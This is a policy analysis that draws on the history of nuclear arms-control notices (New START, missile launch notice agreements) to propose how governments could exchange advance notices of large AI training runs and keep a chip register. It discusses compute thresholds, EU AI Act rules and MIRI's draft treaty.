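| 28 February 2023 | Russia formally notifies the United States that it is suspending the treaty and stops sending treaty notices the same day |
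| March 2023 | Russia rejects an American proposal for an emergency meeting of the treaty's commission |
| 14 March 2023 | The United States tells Russia that the suspension is legally invalid |
| 30 March 2023 | The United States withholds its six-monthly list after confirming that Russia will not send one |
| 15 May 2023 | The United States publishes its overall totals anyway |
| 1 June 2023 | The United States stops sending treaty notices, revokes Russian inspectors' visas and says it will not provide telemetry |
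| December 2024 | Russia repeats that it will keep to the treaty's main limits but declines to discuss American concerns |
| 5 February 2026 | The treaty expires |

The commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year, was the place to settle disputes about this. The *Report to Congress* says Russia had been failing to convene it since 2022. So by the time Russia suspended the treaty, the two sides had already lost inspections and the usual forum for raising complaints about their loss.

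The New START messages then stopped. At the 2022 rate, Russia would have sent about 2,600 more before the treaty expired, and the United States about 3,200. Each country also missed six full lists. The histories of individual weapons soon went out of date. Russia could move a missile from storage to a launcher, or destroy it, without telling the Americans.

When the US Department of State announced the June measures, it also said the United States would keep giving notices under the separate agreements of 1988 and 1989.

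#### The two legal positions

The United States argued that Russia had no legal right to suspend the treaty and was still bound by it, so every missing list or notice was a new violation. It called its own refusals "lawful countermeasures". Under international law, a country may withhold something it owes a violator in order to make the violator comply, provided the response is proportionate and reversible. The United States told Russia about the measures in advance and promised to lift them if Russia returned to compliance.

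Russia's foreign ministry argued in February 2023 that the United States had broken the treaty first. It said the Americans had stopped counting some submarine launchers and bombers after converting them in ways that Russia did not accept. It also argued that American hostility over Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which the two countries had signed the treaty. When Russia refused inspections in 2022, it said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it harder for its inspectors to reach the United States. The Americans replied that they had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June of that year.

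Treaty law allows a country to suspend a treaty if the other side commits a serious breach or, in rare cases, if circumstances change fundamentally. New START had a clause on withdrawal but none on suspension, and no court ruled on the dispute. Russia's complaint about the converted launchers and bombers was not new, and it might have looked stronger if Russia had kept using the commission set up to hear such complaints. The complaint also concerned a small part of the treaty, while Russia stopped carrying out nearly all of it except the limits.

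The American countermeasures look more like the bargaining over the Hague Code than like Russia's suspension, because Washington offered to resume as soon as Moscow did. Russia never resumed the notices or the lists, and the United States went on withholding its own.

#### What the United States could still see

The *Report to Congress* says American officials had "high confidence" that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But they thought Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Without the lists and inspections, they could not tell whether it had. The report concludes that Russia's noncompliance did not threaten American national security. This judgment deserves some weight because the State Department had an incentive to make Russia look bad.

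Satellites and other sensors could still reveal a large build-up. The data exchanges had mainly helped with small differences, which mattered for judging compliance but much less for the military balance. The report adds that even a full return to inspections and data exchanges would have left some uncertainty about the number of warheads.

#### Where talks stood after Shenzhen

President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits after it expired, to give the two countries time to negotiate. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. China has little reason to accept limits. It has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*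 (2026).

The three presidents promised dialogue in Shenzhen on 19 November but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration was not ambitious and said it would not force anyone to comply. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would stay in touch. The Arms Control Association was unimpressed because the same three countries have held formal talks on nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

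Launch notices would be an obvious subject for a dialogue on nuclear risks. In May, Alberque and colleagues recommended using American–Chinese summits to build on China's notice of its 2024 test. The Shenzhen summit produced no agreement to do so.

### Do narrow agreements last longer?

The wider record supports only in part the conclusion of Alberque and colleagues that modest notice agreements last while intrusive systems often fail.

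| Arrangement | What it involved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch notices, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area | Still operating |
| India–Pakistan launch notices, 2005 | Notice of most ballistic missile tests | Still operating, with complaints about missing notices |
| China–Russia launch notices, 2009 | Notices before and after missile and space launches | Extended to 2030 |
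| Hague Code, 2002 | Launch notices and yearly reports among many countries | Still operating, with uneven compliance |
| US–China memoranda, 2014 | Voluntary notices, and safety rules for ships and aircraft | China did not apply the safety rules in disputed waters |
| US–Russian warning center and notification system, 2000 | Shared warning data, more notices and a building in Moscow | Never started |
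| NATO–Russia airspace initiative | Shared air traffic data from both sides' radar stations | Operating in 2011, abandoned in 2014 |
| New START, 2011 | Lists, notices, inspections and telemetry | Suspended after 12 years |

The bilateral launch notices have lasted, but that does not prove the parties comply. India and Pakistan still accuse each other of missing notices. China and Russia keep theirs secret, so nobody outside the two governments knows how often either has used its allowance or failed to send a notice.

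Some broad agreements also worked for a long time. START I was far more intrusive than any launch notice agreement, yet it ran for its full 15 years. New START operated for about 12 years before Russia suspended it. The modest memoranda between the United States and China achieved little. One of them, supplemented in 2015, set safety rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, but China refused to apply the rules in parts of the South China Sea that it claims. By 2019 it had stopped responding to American requests for briefings on the memorandum.

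Cost explains some of the failures. It helped to stall the joint warning center and, along with technical complexity, delayed the airspace initiative, through which NATO and Russia shared information about aircraft so that they could respond to hijackings. They had hoped to have the initiative working by the end of 2008, and it was not working until 2011. But cost cannot explain why Russia stopped its New START notices in 2023. Its center in Moscow stayed open and continued to send launch notices, so sending the New START notices too would have cost very little.

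Disputes about other subjects explain more of these breakdowns. Russia held up the notification system of 2000 because of American missile defences. NATO and Russia gave up the airspace initiative after Russia annexed Crimea, although they had already solved the technical problems. Russia suspended New START because of the war in Ukraine. In August 2022, during a crisis over Taiwan, China broke off its military contacts with the United States. The US Department of Defense has complained that China uses such contacts to reward or punish Washington. That is a rival's description, but China has repeatedly cut off the contacts.

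Still, the war in Ukraine did not end the launch notices, partly because they had their own agreement, which Russia could keep while suspending New START. But a separate agreement was not enough to protect the Hague Code notices in 2008, and Russia could also have left the 1988 agreement on a year's notice. The more important reason is probably that a launch notice also protects the country that sends it. A report that a missile has moved from storage to a launcher mainly helps the other side, and the sender benefits through the information it gets in return. A country can withhold such reports in a dispute without putting itself in immediate danger.

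This would also explain why broad agreements are more vulnerable. An agreement that covers more information will include more that is useful mainly to the receiver, and it gives each government more to withhold when relations deteriorate.

A data exchange between India and Pakistan fits the same pattern. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every year since 1992, through repeated crises, they have exchanged lists of the sites with their coordinates. Each list identifies important targets, but the country that supplies it gets some protection in return because its rival has promised not to attack them. Notice of an AI training run would not protect its sender, so unless the agreement offered something else, a country could easily stop sending notices during a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports.

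## Which training runs would have to be declared, and when

The 1988 agreement could cover "any launch" without defining the word, but a training run has no single moment like a launch. Developers run small experiments for months before the main computation and keep adjusting the model after its release. Before two governments could exchange notices, they would have to agree on where one run ends and the next begins, and on how large a run must be to require a notice and so count as a "covered run".

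The European Union has already had to answer both questions. Its main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires developers to notify the European Commission of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a model's lifecycle begins when its large pre-training run starts and includes everything the developer later does to the model. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

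### How fast a run passes a threshold

Developers can estimate a run from the model's parameters and tokens, or they can work from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The share of peak accounts for time chips spend waiting. If a developer adds chips partway through a run, it applies the formula to each period separately and sums the results.

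A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second if it achieves 40% of its peak. That is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or about 3.1 × 10^26 in 90 days. A cluster a tenth of that size takes ten times as long to pass each threshold.

| Threshold | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
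| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 289 days |

Suppose a rule required notice only when a run crossed 10^26 FLOP. The developer of the 90-day run would send notice on day 29, with two months of training left. A developer that planned to stop at 1.1 × 10^26 would send notice the same day, but its run would end three days later. The rule would therefore give the least warning of runs that end just above the threshold. It would also give less warning as clusters grow, since a million chips would pass 10^26 in under three days.

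Notice before the start avoids this problem but depends on a plan, which the developer may get wrong or change. This weakness is tolerable because missile notices are also statements of intent and because, according to the AI Act's preamble, developers allocate computing in advance and so can know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. The two kinds of notice also work well together. A developer could give notice before starting a run if the planned total is above the threshold. For a run planned to stay below it, the developer could give notice as soon as it expects the run to exceed it.

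The 24 hours' notice in the 1988 agreement would be too short for a government that wants to react to a rival's training run. Its response window, the time in which a reaction can still help, is the notice period plus the length of the run. Thirty days' notice would extend that window from 90 days to 120 for a 90-day run, and from three days to 33 for a three-day run on a million chips.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as one operation. Many chips can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever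 is higher. If a rule converted everything to 16-bit operations, a developer could halve its declared total by training in 8-bit.

### Adding up a run

Most ways of evading a threshold involve dividing the work. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25, saves it, and a month later starts a second run from the saved copy with another 6 × 10^25. Neither run reaches the threshold, but training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26. The total for any run that starts from a saved copy therefore has to include the compute already used to train that copy. New START closed a similar loophole by counting a missile's first stage as the missile.

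Developers can also train several models separately and merge them, for example by averaging their parameters. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the computation that went into all the merged models. If those models started from the same saved copy, it would make sense to count the computation that went into that copy only once.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which can pick up much of the teacher's ability for far less computation. The guidelines leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, which does little harm if that training required its own notice. They do count the computation the teacher uses to generate training text for the student, including text the developer discards. Publicly accessible text is exempt, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the text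 it generates, but its competitors could then use it too.

#### Several sites

The 100,000 chips might be in four data centers of 25,000 each. In 90 days each site would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so no site would pass 10^26 FLOP on its own. The rule therefore has to count all the computation that goes into one model, whoever owns the chips and wherever they are. The developer has to make the declaration, because a company that rents out one of the sites sees only a quarter of the work.

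In an agreement between governments, it could also be unclear which state must declare a run. An American company might train a model on rented chips in a country that has not joined the agreement. MIRI's draft makes each state responsible for runs by anyone "within its jurisdiction", which may not settle who must declare this one. It would be safer to require notice from both the developer's home country and the country where the chips are. Duplicate notices would do little harm if they made clear that they referred to the same run.

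In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) observes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures. None has built an independent technical way to check whether a developer has spread a run across reporting boundaries.

#### Reinforcement learning on an old model

A running total works badly for a model that is already above the threshold. Suppose a developer used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model last year and now wants to improve it with reinforcement learning. If the total is the only test, even a trivial adjustment needs a notice. If only the new training counts, the developer can add 9 × 10^25 FLOP without telling anyone. A better rule would require a new notice whenever the computation used since the last notice passes a set amount. The count should include the computation the model uses to attempt its practice tasks, which can be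 a large part of reinforcement learning.

The EU has a test of this kind for companies that modify someone else's model. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the modifying company takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model in this example, the company could use up to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP without giving notice. The larger the original model, the more computation another company can add without notice, which seems the wrong way round. The original developer apparently doesn't have to send a second notice, because its later work belongs to the same model, but it does have to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date.

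MIRI's draft sets a fixed limit instead. It would ban any further training run of more than 10^23 FLOP on a model that existed before the agreement. That limit is less than 1/600 of what the one-third test would allow here.

#### Runs that grow or stop early

Suppose a developer plans to spend 8 × 10^25 FLOP, gives no notice, and then extends the run because the results are good. For such cases, EU law requires developers to track their actual and expected compute use throughout and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. But at the rate of the 100,000-chip cluster, the run would go from 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in six days. A rule meant to give warning should require notice before the extension begins. MIRI's draft is closer to this, since the international body would approve a set of small changes in advance and the developer would report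 each one when making it.

Some runs will pass the threshold even though the developer honestly estimated that they would stay below it. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could properly estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that ends up using 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. To cover such runs, a rule could require notice whenever the estimate plus its margin of error reaches the threshold.

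A run may also end well short of its declared size. For example, a developer might announce a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but training goes wrong and stops on day ten at 3.5 × 10^25. The notice, unlike a launch notice, should stay open until the developer closes it. The 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP should stay on record for the saved copy and count toward the total if the developer resumes training from it. If the developer deletes the copy and starts again from random parameters, the new model's total can start from zero. The guidelines similarly exclude experiments that helped only through what people learned from them.

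### What EU law requires

The EU notice is due "without delay" and no later than two weeks after the model passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a duty to notify when developing such a model. The guidelines tell developers to make their estimate before the large pre-training run starts, so the notice will often arrive before or early in the run.

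The law doesn't guarantee that, however. If a developer finishes its estimate the day before the run starts, the two-week deadline falls on day 13 of the run. By then, the 100,000-chip cluster would have performed 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold. The requirement to notify "without delay" should normally lead to an earlier notice, but the Act sets no minimum time between notice and start. That may not matter much to the Commission, which mainly needs to know which companies have to assess and reduce their models' risks, but a rival government would care more about the two-week delay.

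A developer can argue in its notice that its model does not pose the risks that the Act presumes above 10^25 floating-point operations, but it must supply evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. This arrangement would be useful in any notice system, because a dispute about a model's risks does not delay the notice.

The duty already applies to developers outside the EU if they put a model on the European market, so American and Chinese companies may have to notify the European Commission. But the Act does not require the Commission to pass these notices to the US or Chinese governments.

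The Act also leaves a gap because it defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. A developer that keeps a model for its own research may therefore owe no notice until it decides to sell the model. In December 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic published figures for unreleased internal models from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model scored well above Anthropic's strongest released model. An agreement meant to prevent surprise would need to cover internal models, whether or not their developers intend to sell them.

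The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million and restrict a model's access to the market. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called on the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, including their figures for computation.

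In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and EU governments. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold without a new law. Still, tens of models would be a light load for the notice system. The American and Russian risk reduction centers exchanged more New START messages than that in an average month of 2022.

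### The American rule that lapsed

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Ansari notes that it also covered companies that rent out large clusters, defined as those with a speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal connections. The government would therefore have learned about the equipment as well as the runs. The 100,000-chip cluster has a peak speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second, and at 40% of that speed it would pass the 10^26 threshold for runs in about a month.

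In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have declared any covered run or cluster they planned for the next six months. This would have given the government much more warning than the EU's two-week deadline, and a developer could have listed a run before fixing its exact starting date. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on which the proposal was based.

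California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. But the developer's main report on a model isn't due until the model's release, which is too late to give advance notice of the training run.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft sets far lower thresholds, because its purpose is to stop AI from becoming much more capable. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold with 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, and with 100,000 chips. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. MIRI's figures for it assume 8-bit training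 at half of peak speed.)

| Threshold | Rule in the draft | 16 H100 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report before the start, then approval and monitoring | 7 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models older than the agreement | 73 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training runs | 2 years | 7 hours |

If developers gave notice only on reaching the first threshold, a large cluster could pass it before anyone had read the message, so the draft requires the report before the run starts. In another version of the text, *Article IV*, a run counts as approved if the international body does not respond within 30 days, although the body can extend its review without limit. A developer would have to report about a month ahead unless it expected a quick answer.

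The draft's chip rules also make it harder to split up a training run. Small groups of chips can stay unmonitored only if their owners do not network them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. The 16-chip limit on such groups and the training thresholds support each other, because a developer that stayed within the limit would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The ban at 10^24 FLOP would have covered models that already existed when MIRI wrote the draft. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Governments that wanted only to be notified could use the 10^22 threshold without the bans, but would receive a great many notices about models of no strategic interest. MIRI chose that level partly because hobbyists would not reach it by accident, not to identify the runs a rival government would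 most want to know about.

### The case against compute as the trigger

Governments want to know how capable a model will be, and total FLOP is a stand-in for that. MIRI would prefer limits based on capability, but it points out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. A developer does have to plan in advance how many chips it will use and for how long, so compute is a practical trigger for advance notice even if it is a rough measure of danger.

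Training with the same amount of computation produces a more capable model every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, 2.8 × 10^24 in two years and 4.6 × 10^23 in three. A threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^25 within about 15 months to keep covering the same ability. The figure is an estimate and progress will be uneven, but a fixed threshold would become outdated quickly.

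Yet governments have also faced pressure to raise their thresholds. In 2024 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described 10^26 as an emerging standard that should rise over time, so that it would affect only a few of the largest systems. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, and reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. Both positions make sense because they serve different aims. A government has to raise the threshold as clusters grow if it wants to hear only about the largest runs, but lower it if it wants to hear about every run that could produce a certain dangerous ability.

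This second aim also becomes harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that as dangerous abilities need less computation, more actors can break an agreement, and their smaller facilities are harder to find.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many took far less and that people often overestimate the computation behind the company's models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user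 replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP.

Even so, the old American threshold would have missed most of a leading developer's releases in 2026. Each missed model would have taken less than 29 days to train on the 100,000-chip cluster. The EU threshold may have covered many of them, but it is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many.

Compute thresholds can still be useful for notice. A threshold that is too low does less harm in a notice system than in a ban, because the developer only has to send a message about an unimportant run. Each notice discloses something, though, so developers would resist very low thresholds. A rule could also require notice of a run of any size that a developer expects to produce its most capable model so far. The developer's forecast might be wrong, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it was dishonest, but the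 rule would cover efficient runs that the FLOP threshold misses. EU law has a weaker provision that lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its abilities, though the Commission would usually have to see the model first.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

On 22 November OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested a measure that takes better algorithms into account. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. People often convert this into perplexity:

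perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.1 and a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A developer with a more efficient algorithm will reach a lower loss with the same number of FLOP, so a loss threshold would not go out of date in the same way as a compute threshold.

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Governments could require notice at the same limits. Developers would not necessarily have to wait until a run reached a limit to give notice, because they use small training runs to forecast the loss of large ones.

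Kaplan values loss as a research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured after pre-training, so it doesn't include what reinforcement learning adds. Much of a modern model's skill at coding and science comes from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would push developers to use more of it. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. For example, a developer could improve a model's score by training it on the test text, without making the model generally better.

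A loss threshold would also be difficult for rivals to use, because two loss figures are comparable only if both developers test their models on the same text and account for differences in how they split it into tokens. An American and a Chinese developer would have to agree on that text and keep it out of their training data. Compute has counting problems too, but it would not require a shared test. For now, loss looks more useful as a second trigger for declaration than as a replacement for FLOP.

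Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a system that doesn't require defining individual runs. Each company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, label it by type, and publish each type's share of the total. In their example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its computation on research to make its models more capable, and one that is slowing down spends 20%. They concede that companies could game the basic version, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A developer would gain nothing by splitting a run into parts. But the logs record work that has already happened, so they could not replace advance notice.

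### A wait before AI helps to build its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that depends on how a developer uses a model. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines American legislation that would include a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on a Reuters report.

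The start of this waiting period could be a second date for notices between governments, though Amodei did not propose it for that purpose. A developer would report that a model had finished training and that the waiting period had begun. Other governments would then have two or three months before the model could speed up its developer's research, even if its training had used too few FLOP to require advance notice.

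However, it would be hard to identify when a model starts helping to build its successor, because this happens when engineers begin using it for their ordinary work, and nothing visible happens at the data center. The rule would also need a test for "much stronger", so the problem of measuring capability would remain. Dean and Larsen suggest that their logs could help verify such waiting periods.

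Anthropic has given something close to a voluntary advance notice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had delayed a training run. According to the newsletter, Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its rivals therefore know roughly when the run should begin, but these reports do not give its size or location.

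## What a training-run notice and a chip register would contain

A formal notice would include the size and location that press reports on Anthropic's next run left out. Governments could model it on missile launch notices, which have a few short entries that a duty officer can read in a minute.

### From a launch form to a training form

A notice under the 1988 agreement gives a date, a launch area and an impact area. A Hague Code notice can also give the general class of missile or rocket, the planned direction, and whether to expect one launch or several, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*. Most of these entries have a counterpart in AI training.

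| Launch notice | Training notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Message number | Message number, plus the number of any earlier message that it changes | The reader can follow one run through several messages |
| Planned date | Start window and expected length | A start date alone does not show when the model will be ready |
| Launch area | Sites and clusters | The reader can look up how many chips are there |
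| Class of missile | Class of run | New models and improved old ones call for different reactions |
| One launch or several | One model per notice | A developer cannot hide a second run behind the first |
| Impact area | No clear counterpart | |
| No counterpart | Planned FLOP | The size of the run is the main reason to announce it |

Three classes of run would probably be enough: pre-training from random parameters, further pre-training of a saved copy, and post-training such as reinforcement learning. If the run starts from a saved copy, the notice should also give the computation already used to train that copy. Governments may want to exempt some kinds of AI. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But every exemption gives developers a reason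 to mislabel a run, and exemptions are less necessary for a notice system than for a ban.

The impact area is harder to replace. Radar crews can compare it with a missile's path, but a trained model has no fixed destination, since its owner can copy it to any data center. The developer could instead state, yes or no, whether it expects this to be its most capable model so far. That would be more useful than a description of the model's intended use, which the developer might not know yet and nobody could check. The recipient would have to check the rest of the notice by comparing the declared computation with the chips and time available.

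MIRI's draft would require much more. Before a run above its reporting threshold, a state would have to provide all the training code and data. Staff of an international body would examine this material under supervision, with their access logged. The body needs the code and data because its inspectors have to approve each run and check that it uses only permitted techniques. A government that only receives notice doesn't need the code, and a developer would be very reluctant to show a rival its algorithms.

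### When to send a message

The 1988 agreement usually requires one message per launch. A training run lasts longer than a launch, and a foreign satellite cannot detect when it begins or ends, so the developer's government would have to send more messages.

| | Launch notice, 1988 | Training notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 24 hours | 30 days before the start window opens |
| Validity | 4 days | 14 days |
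| Postponement | New notice if the delay exceeds 4 days | New window if the delay exceeds 14 days, and a completely new notice after 90 days |
| Cancellation | No message | Message within 5 days |
| Change of size | Not applicable | Message before the extra training begins |
| Start and end | No message | Message within 48 hours of each |

Thirty days' notice gives diplomats time to pass the message to technical experts, who can then ask questions before the run starts. A longer notice period would require developers to announce plans they were still likely to change.

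A developer may easily miss its planned date while getting tens of thousands of chips to work together, so a four-day window would be too short. China and Russia allow 14 days for their launches. A longer delay would require a message but not another 30-day wait, because the other side has already been warned. Without a limit, however, a developer could announce a run, keep postponing it and start whenever it liked, so after 90 days it should have to begin again with a new notice.

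A rival that has begun to react to a notice needs to know if the training run is cancelled, but New START's usual five-day deadline for reporting changes should be soon enough.

The rule on size needs some tolerance, but the European Commission's 30% margin would let a 90-day run continue for 27 extra days without a message. A 10% tolerance would allow nine. The developer would have to send a message before starting any larger extension. If the extension were big enough to need a notice on its own, the full 30-day notice period would apply. This would prevent a developer from announcing a small run and then making it several times larger with little warning.

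Sometimes training goes wrong and the developer has to start again from random parameters. If the new run uses the same clusters and stays within the declared size, a message with the new end date should be enough. A second 30-day wait would leave expensive chips idle and give developers a reason to hide failed runs.

The closing notice, due within 48 hours, should give the end date, the computation used and whether the developer has kept a saved copy. The unused US–Russian memorandum of December 2000 set the same deadline for reporting a launch. The other side learns from the closing notice that a new model exists. The notice also discourages developers from exaggerating their plans to keep their options open, because anyone can compare the planned totals with the actual ones.

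### A notice for the run on 100,000 chips

Suppose an American company plans the 90-day run on 100,000 chips, spread over four sites. It owns three of them and rents the fourth, in Norway, from a cloud company. On 1 March 2027 the American government sends this notice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Message | US/2027/003, advance notice |
| Developer | Company A, United States |
| Operators | Company A at three sites, Company B at one |
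| Start window | 31 March to 13 April 2027 |
| Expected length | 90 days |
| Clusters | US-0112, US-0113, US-0127 and NO-0008, with 25,000 chips each |
| Class of run | Pre-training from random parameters |
| Earlier computation | None |
| Planned computation | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, in 16-bit operations |
| Developer's most capable model so far? | Yes, expected |

If the run starts on 5 April, the start message is due by 7 April. The run passes 10^26 FLOP on 3 May, but this requires no message because the notice already covers it. In June the company decides to train for 20 more days, adding 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 22% more than planned, so the government has to send a change notice before the extra training begins on 4 July. Without the extension, the run would have ended on 3 July and the closing notice would have been due on 5 July.

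A Chinese analyst learns from the first notice that a large new model will probably exist by early July, about four months later. The analyst can also check whether the declared total is plausible. At full speed, the four clusters could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and the declared total is a plausible 40% of that. If the notice had declared only 10^26 FLOP for the same chips and period, the chips would have been running at 13% of their peak, and the analyst would have good reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

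The notice does not disclose the model's design. By the usual rule of thumb, the declared total could mean one trillion parameters trained on 52 trillion tokens, or two trillion trained on 26 trillion. The notice also omits how efficient the company's algorithms are, what data it uses, and how much reinforcement learning it plans for later. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the notice how capable the model will be. The notice also gives no evidence about other clusters, where the company might be training something it has not declared.

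### What the register would number

An entry such as "NO-0008" is useful only if the reader can look up what is there. A chip register would list the chips, their owners and their locations. New START numbered each missile, but a data center offers a choice of things to number:

| Item with a number | Entries for 100,000 chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | The list changes with every repair |
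| Server with 8 chips | 12,500 | The owner can replace chips inside it |
| Rack with 72 chips | About 1,390 | The owner can replace chips inside it |
| Cluster | 4 | Nobody can trace a chip that leaves |

Numbering both chips and clusters is probably the most practical arrangement. Notices would refer to clusters, and the register would list the chip numbers for each one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines the two this way. Its register covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network, which stops an owner from dividing a cluster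 on paper.

MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, since many data centers do not train AI and few companies can make the chips. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made advanced chips in 2023. A register could therefore record new chips before they are sold.

New START let each owner choose the numbers for its own weapons. For chips, the manufacturer is better placed to assign identities because it can build a secret digital key into each one. The H100 already has such keys. A chip can use its key to sign a message, which proves its identity better than a printed number that anyone can copy. A well-equipped government might still extract the key and use it in another device, since chip makers did not design their security to stop such an attacker.

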